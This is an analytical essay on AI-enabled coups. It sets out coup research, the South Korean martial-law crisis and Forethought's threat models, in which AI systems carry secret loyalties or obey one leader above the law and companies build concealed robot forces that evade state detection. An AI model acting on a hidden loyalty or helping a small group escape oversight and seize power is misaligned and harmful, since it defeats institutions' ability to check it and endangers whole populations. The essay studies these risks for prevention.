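# AI, robots and unconstitutional seizures of power: what a coup would require, and how states might detect and answer preparation

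## What a coup is, and why it has always needed many people

A coup, or coup d'état, is an illegal attempt by people inside a state or its elite to take control of the government by force or the threat of it. The plotters are usually soldiers who want to remove a president or prime minister. In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or *autogolpe*, the sitting leader unlawfully removes the limits on their own power. A handful of people can plan either kind of coup, but many more have to go along with it. Troops must obey the new orders or at least stay in barracks, officials must keep administering, and the population must turn up for work.

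Three researchers at Forethought, an institute that studies AI strategy, have argued that this dependence could end. Their 2025 paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*, describes how one person or a very small group might seize a state by using AI systems for work that would otherwise need many human supporters. No such coup has happened, and the argument is a forecast about systems much more capable than those of 2025. Judging it requires some idea of what human supporters contributed to past coups.

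### Where a coup ends and something else begins

Political scientists long used the word "coup" loosely. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) compared fourteen earlier definitions and defined a coup attempt as an illegal and open move by soldiers, or other powerful people who hold a place in the state, to remove the chief executive. The Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin in 1979 does not count, because foreigners did it. The Iranian coup of 1953 does, because Iranians overthrew Mosaddeq, even if the CIA backed them. Nepalese police who revolted over their food rations were mutineers, since they never challenged the prime minister. A Thai general who publicly advised his prime minister to resign in 2008 was not attempting a coup, because he broke no law. A coup attempt does not require bloodshed, and most involve none.

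Unlike coups, revolutions and civil wars draw on large numbers of people with no position in the state, such as the students whose protests drove South Korea's President Rhee from office in 1960, or the rebels who launched an offensive against El Salvador's government in 1981. The distinction was less clear in Madagascar in October 2025, when weeks of protest ended with an elite army unit changing sides and its commander taking the presidency. The Institute for Security Studies' *The Madagascar upheaval* considers the label "coupvolution" for this outcome. In allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*, John Chin, who leads the team behind Colpus, a dataset of coups since 1946, offers a usable test based on how soldiers and elites behave rather than how violent the crowd is. Protesters in Nepal had toppled a government a month earlier, but the army stayed in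 its quarters, so Chin does not call it a coup.

Executive coups need separate treatment because Powell and Thyne exclude them, having removed 52 events in which the leader seized power. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, defines self-coups as rapid moves by sitting leaders against their own governments and verifies 147 of them between 1950 and 2022. Their speed distinguishes them from democratic backsliding, in which a leader gathers power over years through steps that each look more or less legal. Lee, in *Not Too Unrealistic a Future of Liberal Democracy*, calls backsliding "slow crumbling". Goldsmith concedes that the two overlap, and some writers do not separate them at all. Tom Davidson, one of Forethought's three authors, uses "executive coup" for the whole of Venezuela's slide from democracy to authoritarian rule, while admitting that nobody can say on which day it happened.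 The difference matters here because a sudden seizure forces soldiers and officials to decide within hours whether to obey a plainly unlawful order, whereas backsliding may never present them with such a clear choice.

The standard definition has another gap that matters for AI. Powell and Thyne's count would exclude the head of a private company who tried to seize the state without help from inside it. Forethought names the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters, so the wider wording, "inside a state or its elite", has to cover them.

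### How often coups happen, and how often they work

Powell and Thyne found 457 coup attempts in 94 states between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7 per cent) succeeded. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet attempt of 1991, which removed Gorbachev for only three, counts as a failure. Chin's longer series, from 1946 to October 2025, has 601 attempts and 299 successes, again about half. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events up to early 2026, but 281 of those are conspiracies that never became attempts.

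That last figure is a reason to be careful with the often-quoted fifty-fifty odds of success. Among the Cline Center's realised and attempted coups, 54 per cent succeeded. Counting conspiracies too lowers the rate to 41 per cent, and many plots leave no record. Plotters who expect to fail tend not to start, so the success rate describes the minority of schemes whose plotters had already found enough support to risk their lives.

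Coup attempts peaked in the mid-1960s and have declined unevenly since. Chin counts ten successful coups in Africa since 2020, and DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) records two coups and a foiled attempt within eight weeks at the end of 2025. Powell and Thyne have since added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 to their running data, and warn that substantial revisions are coming.

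Rich democracies see few coup attempts. Europe accounts for 12 of Powell and Thyne's 457 attempts, or 2.6 per cent, and only a third of those succeeded. A continent is a crude stand-in for wealth and democracy, but the pattern fits the economist Paul Collier's view, reported by Chin, that poverty and low growth drive coups. Worldwide, *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 attempts since 1950 over more than 12,000 country-years, an average of about four per country per century. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020, with high-ranking officers the largest group and civilians a small one.

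### A coup as a guessing game among soldiers

Coups succeed half the time even though the plotters rarely command most of the army. The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which Davidson summarises in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. Soldiers do not want to fight their comrades, and nobody wants to be on the losing side, so each unit tries to work out which side the others will join and joins it. The plotters' main task is to make it look as if they have already won.

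An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Three battalions of equal strength hold a capital, and the side with two of them wins. Each commander prefers the existing government, so being on the winning side is worth 4 to him if the government survives and 3 if the plotters win. Being on the losing side, which means prison or worse, is worth −10. If all three expect the others to stay loyal, they stay loyal and each gets 4. If all three expect the others to join the coup, they join and each gets 3, although they would all prefer the first outcome. Both outcomes are equally stable, because a commander who switches alone ends up on the losing side and gets −10.

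Now the First Battalion declares for the plotters. The commander of the Second faces these payoffs:

| Second Battalion's choice | Third stays loyal | Third joins the coup |
|---|---|---|
| Stay loyal | 4 | −10 |
| Join the coup | 3 | 3 |

Once one battalion has publicly defected, joining it is safe, since two battalions out of three win. Staying loyal is risky because the Third might join too. If *p* is the probability that it does, loyalty is worth 4 − 14*p* on average, which is less than the 3 from joining when *p* exceeds 1/14, or about 7 per cent. Before anyone had moved, a commander who thought each of the other two equally and independently likely to defect would have joined only if that likelihood exceeded about 53 per cent. The public defection lowers the threshold without changing any commander's preferences. The exact figure depends on the punishment for losing. If it were −2 instead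 of −10, the threshold would be one in six.

This is why plotters have tried to seize radio and television stations. A broadcast reaches every commander at once, and each knows the others heard it. If no one contradicts it, the silence is further evidence that the others will go along. Seizing a palace or a ministry works the same way, whatever the building's practical use. In Davidson's limiting cases, a tenth of an army can win if the rest are unsure of one another, but a third will lose to two-thirds who all know they are on the same side.

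Chin's data fit the account. In a typical attempt, he writes in allAfrica, much of the military stays neutral and waits to see who is winning. Coups in which no one threatens force succeed 85 per cent of the time, while those that kill more than a thousand people succeed less than 40 per cent of the time. But part of that gap probably exists because plotters who already have the support of the whole high command don't need to shoot.

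The Niger attempt of August 2026, by contrast, failed. Mutineers targeted the presidential palace, the airport and the state broadcaster, which went off air for a little over an hour, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes*. The presidential guard held and retook the air base with Russian paramilitaries, who fought alongside it and flew drones. In allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026), coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou points to the alleged role of junior officers and frontline soldiers, worn down by an insurgency that their generals had promised to end. On Chin's figures, junior officers are poor at persuading everyone else that they have already won.

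An older account, Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook*, from the late 1960s, instead treats the modern state as a machine that runs on routine obedience. Plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of it and use that part to cut the government off from the rest. On this view, a broadcaster matters because the government needs it to call for help. Most of the state never has to be persuaded, because clerks and policemen keep taking orders from whoever holds the usual office. Singh would reply that holding office is not enough. Mamadou Dia was Senegal's prime minister when he made his attempt in 1962, and he failed because he could not win support across the military.

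The disagreement becomes important once AI and robots are involved. If obedience is mostly habit, as Luttwak argues, control of a few key systems might be enough to take power. On Singh's account, a plotter has to change what thousands of armed people believe about each other, unless machines control the weapons instead.

### South Korea, December 2024

When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, he was South Korea's commander-in-chief, but the opposition controlled the National Assembly. His decree, as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put all media under military control. *How South Koreans Rejected Martial Law* (2024) points out that the constitution lets a president under martial law take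 measures affecting the executive and the courts but not the legislature. Using the army against the Assembly was therefore probably illegal from the start. Chin and a colleague, writing in Asia Times, class the episode as a self-coup.

Koo reported in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* that prosecutors accused Yoon of sending troops and police to seal off the Assembly before its members could vote down the decree, and of ordering the arrest of its speaker and the leaders of both main parties.

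Then people stopped cooperating. The media ignored the decree. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, called politicians and citizens to the Assembly, and crowds came. *South Korea*, an account in the left-wing journal Links, describes parliamentary officials and party staff inside the building fighting back against the soldiers. A commentary on ArcaMax says the soldiers "proved reluctant to attack the protesters". At 1:02 a.m., 190 members, some from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to repeal martial law, and at about 4:30 Yoon announced he would rescind it.

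The attempt failed without an army mutiny. Troops went where their commanders sent them, but for two and a half hours they acted slowly and without much force, which gave the legislature time to meet. In Singh's terms, the vote and the crowds were public signals that the president was losing, and every soldier could see that the others had seen them.

Many people did obey Yoon, though, so human decency alone does not explain why martial law failed. The army chief served as martial law commander and issued the proclamation. A court later convicted the defence minister and two police chiefs alongside Yoon, and when investigators tried to arrest him in January 2025, his security service and police blocked them. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, partly blames Yoon's politicisation of the security sector for the crisis. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration*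 concludes that the country's democracy "barely survived". The check worked because enough people hesitated at the right moment, and a better-prepared or more popular president might have met less hesitation.

The courts have since made it riskier to obey orders like Yoon's. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 and his defence minister 30 years. ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026) puts the prime minister's sentence at 15 years, and adds that an appeals court shortened the justice minister's term but upheld his conviction for taking part. Its judges reasoned that a man with his career must have known the decree was unconstitutional. In a separate case, over drones that Yoon allegedly sent into Pyongyang to provoke a pretext for martial law, an appeals court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's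 appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The broadest ruling concerned a press secretary whom Yoon had told to draft guidance defending the decree. A lower court had held that presidential aides were not legally exempt from carrying out such an instruction, but the Seoul High Court held that officials need not follow unlawful orders, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. Rulings like these give the next colonel or civil servant who receives an unlawful order more reason to refuse it. Where drones carry out the order instead, the rulings can deter only the people who build and command them.

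### Soldiers, officials, workers

Forethought sorts the people on whom even a dictator depends into three groups: military personnel, civil servants and the wider workforce. South Korea's attempted coup met resistance mainly from soldiers and from people around the legislature who would not stand aside. The workforce usually takes longer to have an effect. Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that had already taken and held power, but faced such widespread dissatisfaction that it eventually handed over to a more democratic government. Strikes and civil disobedience also work because soldiers alone cannot keep a country running.

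Forethought forecasts that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all three groups, but each group would need a different kind of replacement. Replacing soldiers would take drones or ground robots that can act without a person controlling each one. Much of a ministry's work is reading, deciding and writing, which software alone might do, while an economy also needs physical work in warehouses, power stations and hospitals. A plotter who could replace only the soldiers might still take a capital, but would then face the same problem as Ghana's officers.

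## The view that a small group could build its own force

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar think a plotter with very advanced AI might not have to win over any of the army. A company might design and manufacture its own weapons, operate them without soldiers and confront the state from outside. Davidson calls this "self-built hard power".

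Davidson conceded on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he knows of no private group that has developed a new technology and then used it to seize a country. He gave AXRP two reasons why arms makers don't try. A firm with fighter aircraft still needs people to fly them, and the military trains those people to respect the law. Any modern army also buys from many firms, which would all have to conspire. The nearest precedents that came up were an American fruit company that arranged a military coup in a poor country and the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, who marched on Moscow and gave up. Both needed human fighters. Davidson expects AI to weaken both of the obstacles that arms makers face, because autonomous weapons need no crews and a single AI developer could end up designing most of them.

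He also told AXRP that a coup by a company is "necessarily more of a speculative idea" than one by a head of state. The episode notes for another interview with him, *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* on The Cognitive Revolution, put the likelihood of AI-enabled coups at 10 per cent over 30 years. That figure covers all the routes he discusses, so a self-built force accounts for only part of it.

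### Three kinds of control over AI

The argument starts from three risk factors, all of which assume AI far more capable than today's.

Singular loyalty means that an AI system openly obeys one person or small group above the law and institutions. Forethought doesn't expect it by default, since governments and armies will face pressure to make their systems follow the law. But leaders have reasons to want obedient systems, and some legitimate authority to demand them. The right behaviour is also hard to specify. An AI system may know too little to judge whether an order is legal, and in a constitutional crisis the courts and the president may disagree about what the law requires. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company's managers reject extra ethical constraints on an AI system that does engineering work, because the constraints would slow the work. The system then follows any instruction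 that isn't illegal, including some that later make a coup possible.

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve someone other than the people it appears to serve. Forethought compares such a system to a human spy. Researchers have already trained AI systems to conceal an aim. In 2025 Forethought described that deception as basic and easy to discover, and it accepts that detection will improve as well. It is worried partly because an entire AI workforce could derive from a few systems, so one compromised system could do much more damage than one disloyal employee.

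Exclusive access means that a few people control AI capabilities that nobody else can match, for instance in weapons design, strategy or hacking. One project could gain such access if rising costs drove out its competitors, if a government merged rival projects for security, or if a developer automated its own research and got ahead of its rivals. A few people inside a company could also gain it. Most staff would lose access to the most dangerous capabilities on safety grounds, while a chief executive could insist on keeping it. Researchers now have access to powerful models because they need them for their jobs, but a company that had automated those jobs would no longer have the researchers. Davidson suggested to 80,000 Hours that a leader who diverted 1 per cent of such a company's computing power could have the equivalent of a million hard-working people planning how to take power.

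The factors reinforce one another. For example, a president with sole use of a brilliant AI strategist could ask it how to get the army to accept robots that obey him.

### The path that does not start with the army

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI. Three use automated weapons that the state has already deployed. These weapons might have a flawed command structure that puts one leader's orders above the law, be secretly loyal to someone, or be hacked. The fourth is to build a new force quickly and in secret. A head of state or a general might do this by abusing military procurement to equip a personal guard, and an AI executive might do it through industry.

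An army can protect itself against the first three paths by automating slowly, but this does not stop the fourth and might even help the plotter. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that an army that held back from adopting new weapons, perhaps because it feared a coup, would fall further behind a company that did not.

### How many AI workers a company could run

A self-built force would take a vast amount of engineering in a short time. Forethought estimates the available labour from a projection by the research group Epoch that by 2030 the largest AI company will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, an Nvidia chip widely used for AI. Each H100 can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Forethought assumes that the company gets 40 per cent of that in practice, which gives a total of 8 × 10²², or roughly 10²³, operations a second.

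Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI systems did as much thinking per operation as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion of them at human speed. Each would work all 8,760 hours of the year, nearly five times the average American worker's 1,800 or so. The first and last rows below give Forethought's range. The middle row and the last column extend its arithmetic, using its figure of about 20 million full-time research and development workers worldwide.

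| Operations per second in a brain | AI copies | Equivalent human workers | Compared with the world's R&D workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million | a quarter |
| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million | 25 times |
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion | 2,500 times |

Forethought finds the bottom half of the table more plausible because it takes recent AI progress as evidence that the lower brain estimates are closer to the truth, and because it expects AI researchers to keep finding ways to use chips more efficiently. The company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. A system that thought ten times as fast as a person and never stopped would do a month of human thinking in a day.

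The range spans a factor of 10,000, and some of Forethought's claims hold only in part of it, including the claim that a single project's AI could contribute more thought to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Suppose a tenth of the world's researchers work on weapons. They would do 20 million person-years of work in a decade, and matching that in six months would take 40 million human equivalents. The top row provides an eighth of that number, but the middle row provides many times more than needed. Forethought would answer that AI workers will also be more skilled than the average researcher, which could raise their output tenfold or more and make the claim hold even in the top row.

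The number of chips is extrapolated from current trends, but the brain-like efficiency and AI's ability to outperform the best human experts at the relevant work are assumptions. Weapons engineers also have to build and test prototypes, and extra thinkers speed that up only to a limited extent.

### What has changed since April 2025

In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder exists once an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The revised date is a matter of opinion, and the milestone is well short of what a self-built force requires, since a company could automate all its programming and still need people to run a factory. In her essay *Could a company overpower nations?*,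 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that AI systems can already discover so many vulnerabilities in important software that developers have to rely on AI to find and patch them quickly enough.

The gap between the leading companies has stayed small. Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that only these three had ever topped the rankings on a difficult science test. So no company yet has the exclusive access that the argument requires.

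Forethought replies that a lead of a few months could come to matter much more. Davidson gives a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone will bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A company four months behind would then trail the leader by as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT. If that acceleration doesn't come, rivals and governments a few months behind will have AI nearly as good as the leader's.

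Forethought's own notes include evidence that frontier AI development is becoming less concentrated. Four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The cost of training a frontier model rises about 2.5 times a year, but the computing power needed to match a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so less wealthy developers can often catch up within a year or two. Forethought judges these trends weaker than the ones pushing towards concentration. That judgement depends heavily on the forecast that AI progress will accelerate, because a rival that needs a year to catch up is a serious competitor at today's pace but would be irrelevant at the pace Davidson considers possible.

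### The fast version: weapons that few people know about

Davidson's fast scenario takes perhaps a couple of years. AI systems start improving AI, and people are slow to realise how good the newest systems have become at designing weapons. The company that owns them expands into robotics. Its automated factories appear to make only industrial robots, but they also make large numbers of small drones, which almost nobody knows about. The company then uses the drones to seize a few symbolic targets, deters anyone who might resist, and declares victory.

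The scenario requires AI research to speed up so sharply that, within about two years, AI goes from giving no help with weapons to providing hundreds of millions of expert-level workers. It also requires one small group to control those workers while nobody else has anything comparable. If a second company had similar systems, the government could turn to it for help. Both conditions require AI far beyond today's.

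The AI workers must then design weapons good enough for a small force to matter against a national army, with little testing that outsiders could notice. This step requires more of AI than any other in the fast scenario. In his AXRP interview, Davidson says a secret-factory coup relies much more than the other routes on what superintelligent AI could achieve with a modest amount of physical equipment. He mentions "nanobots or just amazing drones" as possible products. No one yet knows whether either could be developed that way.

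The group would also need production to run without people. Building a significant military force today takes many workers over a long time, and Forethought argues that this makes secrecy practically impossible because some of them would notice and report it. Automated production would remove those witnesses, but it requires robots with much more dexterity (the ability to handle varied objects reliably outside a prepared setting) than any factory has now. It would also take time to set up. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that even if robots' skills jumped overnight, people in existing factories would still have to make the robots from real components. The first automated factories would therefore have human builders and suppliers, even if few people worked in the later ones.

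The remaining premises are political. The government must fail to notice or fail to act, and a modest force, which Davidson puts at perhaps as few as 10,000 drones, must be enough to make everyone else give in. He borrows this last step from Singh, but it fits a colonel's coup better than a company's. A colonel could hope to recruit the rest of the army, because a battalion that defects shows other soldiers that people like them are changing sides. Soldiers who see drones around a palace learn only that the company has drones. They may still be afraid, but they have no new reason to think their comrades have defected, so the company would have to rely on fear.

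Forethought itself has doubts about this version. It writes in one note that for a chief executive, going straight for a secret arsenal "seems riskier and less plausible" than first building broad industrial power.

### The slow version: a company too strong to confront

In the slow version, nothing has to be secret at the start. A company with the best AI expands into materials, construction, energy, electronics and robotics, which Davidson describes to 80,000 Hours as "retechnologising the existing industrial base". Growth is extremely fast, and most people welcome it. After some years the company, or a network of firms it controls, owns so many automated factories that it could switch them to making weapons within a few months. The firms could even be independent if they all relied on the same AI and its developer secretly kept some control over the robots.

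The historical model is Britain's lead in the Industrial Revolution, which brought military power along with wealth. Davidson argues that someone who had seized the United States might go on to dominate the world, using a comparison he credits to Carl Shulman, a researcher who discussed AI-enabled seizures of power before Forethought did. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 per cent in 1500 to 8 per cent in 1900. The United States already has about 25 per cent, and if AI raised its output, relative to everyone else's, by the same factor as Britain's rose, its share would reach about 74 per cent. Forethought applies a similar idea within one country. Thousands of firms owned Britain's machines and many thousands of people ran them, so no single industrialist could have turned the country's factories against Parliament. That safeguard would be missing if AI ran the industrial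 base for one owner.

Like the fast version, the slow version requires AI far better than today's and a lead that rivals can't close, but the company must keep that lead for years. It also needs robots that can do most physical work, though people can work alongside them because the work is lawful and open. This makes the slow version less demanding technically, but the longer timeline gives competitors much more time to copy the technology and governments more time to react.

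The state must also let the company grow, and Forethought gives several reasons why it might. American law permits a monopoly that has not behaved anti-competitively, antitrust cases often take years, and political measures are usually easier to block than to pass. Subsidiaries and friendly owners could make the company look smaller than it is. Governments would also be reluctant to damage a business that was making the country rich and whose taxes could fund much of their spending. About half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, goes to pay for human labour, and Forethought expects a similar fraction to go to AI labour once AI does most jobs better than people.

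Finally, the company's breakout time, from the decision to convert civilian factories to weapons production until a usable force exists, must be shorter than the time the government needs to notice, decide and act. A company with a breakout time of three months could finish before a lawsuit stopped it, but not if the government was willing to send troops to its factories in the first week. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggests that the company would probably already be a military contractor. In that case it might only have to keep the weapons it was due to deliver, and the breakout time could be very short.

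Davidson adds that the company might never need to make the switch, because the threat could be enough if everyone recognised that it could build an overwhelming force. A government that expected to lose a confrontation would give way beforehand, first on taxes or regulation and eventually on who governs. But the threat works only if people know about it, which rules out the secrecy that the fast version needs. A government that sees such a threat coming may also decide to act while it can still win. In Forethought's illustrative scenario, the chief executive orders his robots to build an army of drones after the government tries to break up the company.

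In the extreme case, a company might take control without a coup. Forethought mentions the possibility that a company grows faster than the rest of the economy for so long that it legally buys most of the country's resources and becomes the government in practice. Because the company would have broken no law and threatened nobody, its takeover would not meet the definition of a coup, and a state watching only for weapons would miss it.

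### Relying on Claude for protection from Claude

Cotra reaches a similar conclusion in Planned Obsolescence by asking who would be able to resist. Police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and she likewise expects societies to need AI to protect them from AI, by patching software, detecting fraud, filtering propaganda and stopping assassins' drones. Eventually every army would depend on it. This dependence is tolerable as long as several companies have comparable systems. If one company pulls far ahead while AI is rapidly improving AI, neither human institutions nor anyone else's AI could defend against its systems. Cotra writes that we might have to "rely entirely on Claude", Anthropic's AI model, "to protect ourselves from Claude".

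The leading company would then have two routes to power. It could sell the government AI that remained loyal to the company, as if foreign double agents were running the state. Or it could build its own force by keeping its best systems to itself and using them to develop weapons that threatened the US military. Cotra says the outcome depends on how fast AI improves. Her argument also implies that a suspicious government might fail to act because only the company's own tools would be good enough to inspect its systems.

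She considers keeping several companies level with one another, but thinks this is hard to arrange and conflicts with safety, because a closer race leaves each company less time to make its AI trustworthy. She prefers two legal requirements, with a third party checking compliance. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing that.

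The first requirement conflicts with Forethought's expectation that companies will withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public. Companies would have good reasons to do so, because a model that can design weapons for its maker can also design them for any other customer. Forethought's narrower proposal is that when a capability is too dangerous to publish, developers should share it with several independent groups, such as auditors, legislators from more than one party and allied governments. That would still break the company's monopoly, provided those groups had enough computing power to use what they received.

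### A company and a president together

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin raises the objection that a government would surely stop a company from building a private army. He then suggests, and Davidson agrees, that a president who wants to stay in power but can't persuade the army to help might ally himself with the company instead of stopping it.

A president and an AI company would each supply what the other lacks. South Korea's president had lawful command of his troops in 2024, but they hesitated. A company's robots might not hesitate, but the company has no authority to govern and no legal right to an army. Davidson lists three ingredients that work well together: political power and legitimacy, money, and the thinking that superhuman AI can do. A president has the first, and the leading AI company would have the other two.

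The alliance would also disable the checks that normally restrain each partner. The executive branch enforces the laws on weapons, so a president could stop officials from applying them to the company. Officials who asked about the factories would be told that they make general-purpose robots. That claim is hard to refute when the same machine could serve in a warehouse or an army and the law on such machines is unclear. A president who wants to overstep his powers normally needs soldiers and officials who are willing to help him, but with the company's machines he would need far fewer of them.

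Legislators and judges would remain, but they depend largely on the executive to inform them about military matters and enforce their decisions. Davidson adds that the company could influence legislators by financing their campaigns and bringing jobs to their districts, using AI to tailor its approach to each one. A legislature could still investigate, and employees or officials could come forward, though fewer people would have anything to reveal if AI did most of the work.

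But the partners would have good reason to distrust each other. Forethought expects that after an AI-enabled coup the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI systems, so whichever partner controlled the machines would no longer need the other. A far-sighted president would therefore demand control of the company's AI before helping it, and a far-sighted owner would refuse. That may prevent some alliances, but it is less likely to prevent one that begins without any plan for a coup. Forethought thinks the most plausible plotters start out wanting much more moderate amounts of power. In its early years, such a partnership might involve only defence contracts and lenient regulation.

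## The view that a private robot force would be seen and stopped

A company that meant to overpower a state with robots would first have to build factories, buy parts in bulk and hire people to install the machines, in a country that already has an army, police and courts. Sceptics think it would fail early because physical production is slow and leaves traces, robots lack many of the necessary skills, the government would step in long before the company could match its strength, and too many people would know about the plan.

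Most of the writers who make these arguments were not responding to Forethought. The economic argument comes mainly from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that even very capable AI will take decades to transform the economy.

### From a clever model to a working factory

Narayanan and Kapoor separate inventing new AI methods from making products, deciding to use them, and spreading them through society. A breakthrough in methods can come suddenly, but the later stages have their own speed limits. Their main example is electricity, whose benefits barely showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they had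 to learn by experiment how to organise and train workers for the new layout.

Real-world testing would also slow the development of a private robot force. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving yields better data, but their development took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and developers could expand testing only cautiously. Developing weapons is more like developing self-driving cars than learning chess. A plotter might ignore the safety rules that slow car makers, but would still need time to build and test prototypes.

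Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes tests of AI agents built on models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably at any task three times in ten. Only the first kind can safely work unsupervised. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work and running without people. A company that wanted to build and operate an army without witnesses would need all three. A drone with one narrow job might not have to be general-purpose, but the machines that built and repaired it probably would. Robots also need dexterity, which his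 software tests did not measure.

This is strong evidence against a sudden transformation of the whole economy, but it applies less well to one determined company. Part of the delay with electricity came from thousands of owners each having to learn the same lessons, whereas a single owner can order all of his factories to reorganise. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their original analysis. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they add that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, but they were discussing misuse such as cyberattacks, which need no factories. A company building its own robot force would not have to wait for customers, but it would still have to do the physical work.

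### Why the state might move first

The technology analyst Ben Thompson doubts that a government would ever let a company get so far, according to TBPN Digest's *Ben Thompson* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has compared powerful AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson reasons that if the comparison holds, AI companies can no more expect to control how governments use their product than a private maker of nuclear weapons could. This reasoning should apply even more strongly to a company with its own weapons.

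After Anthropic refused to work with the Pentagon on the terms it wanted, the US government designated the company a supply-chain risk. Sergey's *Questioning Power* reports that officials had previously kept that label for firms such as Huawei. It also quotes a critic, Ball, who objected that the government could have cancelled the contract or written narrower purchasing rules, but chose the most destructive tool it had. If a contract dispute provoked that response, a private arsenal should provoke a stronger one. This inference is weaker for a company allied with the president, because it would be helping the executive branch rather than defying it as Anthropic did.

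A would-be conqueror also gives everyone else a reason to unite. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* points out that powers such as Napoleon's France succeeded at first because they moved faster than their opponents could coordinate, and usually failed once expansion slowed and threatened states had time to form coalitions. By this argument, a company that took ten years to reach superintelligence would be much less likely to dominate than one that got there quickly.

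Davidson concedes part of the case. He told AXRP that American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect one another to be. If a coup is a guessing game about what other soldiers will do, as Singh argues, that shared expectation is itself a defence against one.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that a coup relying on the state's own military AI would be harder to start if the systems' loyalties varied as much as people's do. Davidson replied that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of them, provided the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Such inaction could also help a company with its own force. If an army programmed its machines to stand aside whenever the law was unclear, to stop a president from misusing them, they might also stand aside when a company attacked.

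### The people who would know

Hundreds of people help to develop a frontier AI model, and Davidson told 80,000 Hours that today some of them might notice and report an attempt to make it serve a small group. Producing robots would involve more people who could notice something odd. Suppliers know what they have shipped, rivals would want to know why a competitor was buying far more parts than its sales could explain, and investors would ask where their money had gone. A supplier who did not suspect a coup could still start an inquiry by mentioning a strange order to a journalist or an official.

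People inside AI companies do speak out, though governments don't always act on their warnings. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, publicly warned that humanity could lose control of self-improving AI. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari responded by asking how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn of catastrophe before the industry was regulated. These were general warnings about the technology, and police would have something much more definite to investigate if someone reported undeclared weapons at a particular address.

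Forethought agrees about today's factories. It disagrees with the sceptics about how long a company would go on needing human workers.

### The argument from visibility

People who accept these points often conclude that a private robot force is self-defeating. Once the deployment became visible, the state would seize or nationalise the company, and since any sensible owner would foresee this, nobody would try. Written out in full, the argument has six steps:

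1. Nobody can build a force able to confront a modern state without factories, supplies and staff that outsiders can observe.
2. The state notices them.
3. Officials understand that the company could turn them against the state.
4. The people with the authority to intervene agree to do so.
5. They take control before the company can resist.
6. The owner expects all this, and so never makes the attempt.

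The state is less likely to stop the company than to succeed at any one step. Suppose the traces are always there, and the state has a 90 per cent chance of success at each of four steps (noticing, understanding, agreeing and acting in time), given that the earlier ones succeeded. It then stops the company 66 per cent of the time. If each chance is 80 per cent, it does so only 41 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much deterrence depends on several moderately reliable steps all working. At 66 per cent, an owner who weighed only the odds and the stakes would try if winning were worth to him more than about 1.9 times what he stood to lose. At 41 per cent, that threshold falls to about 0.7 times.

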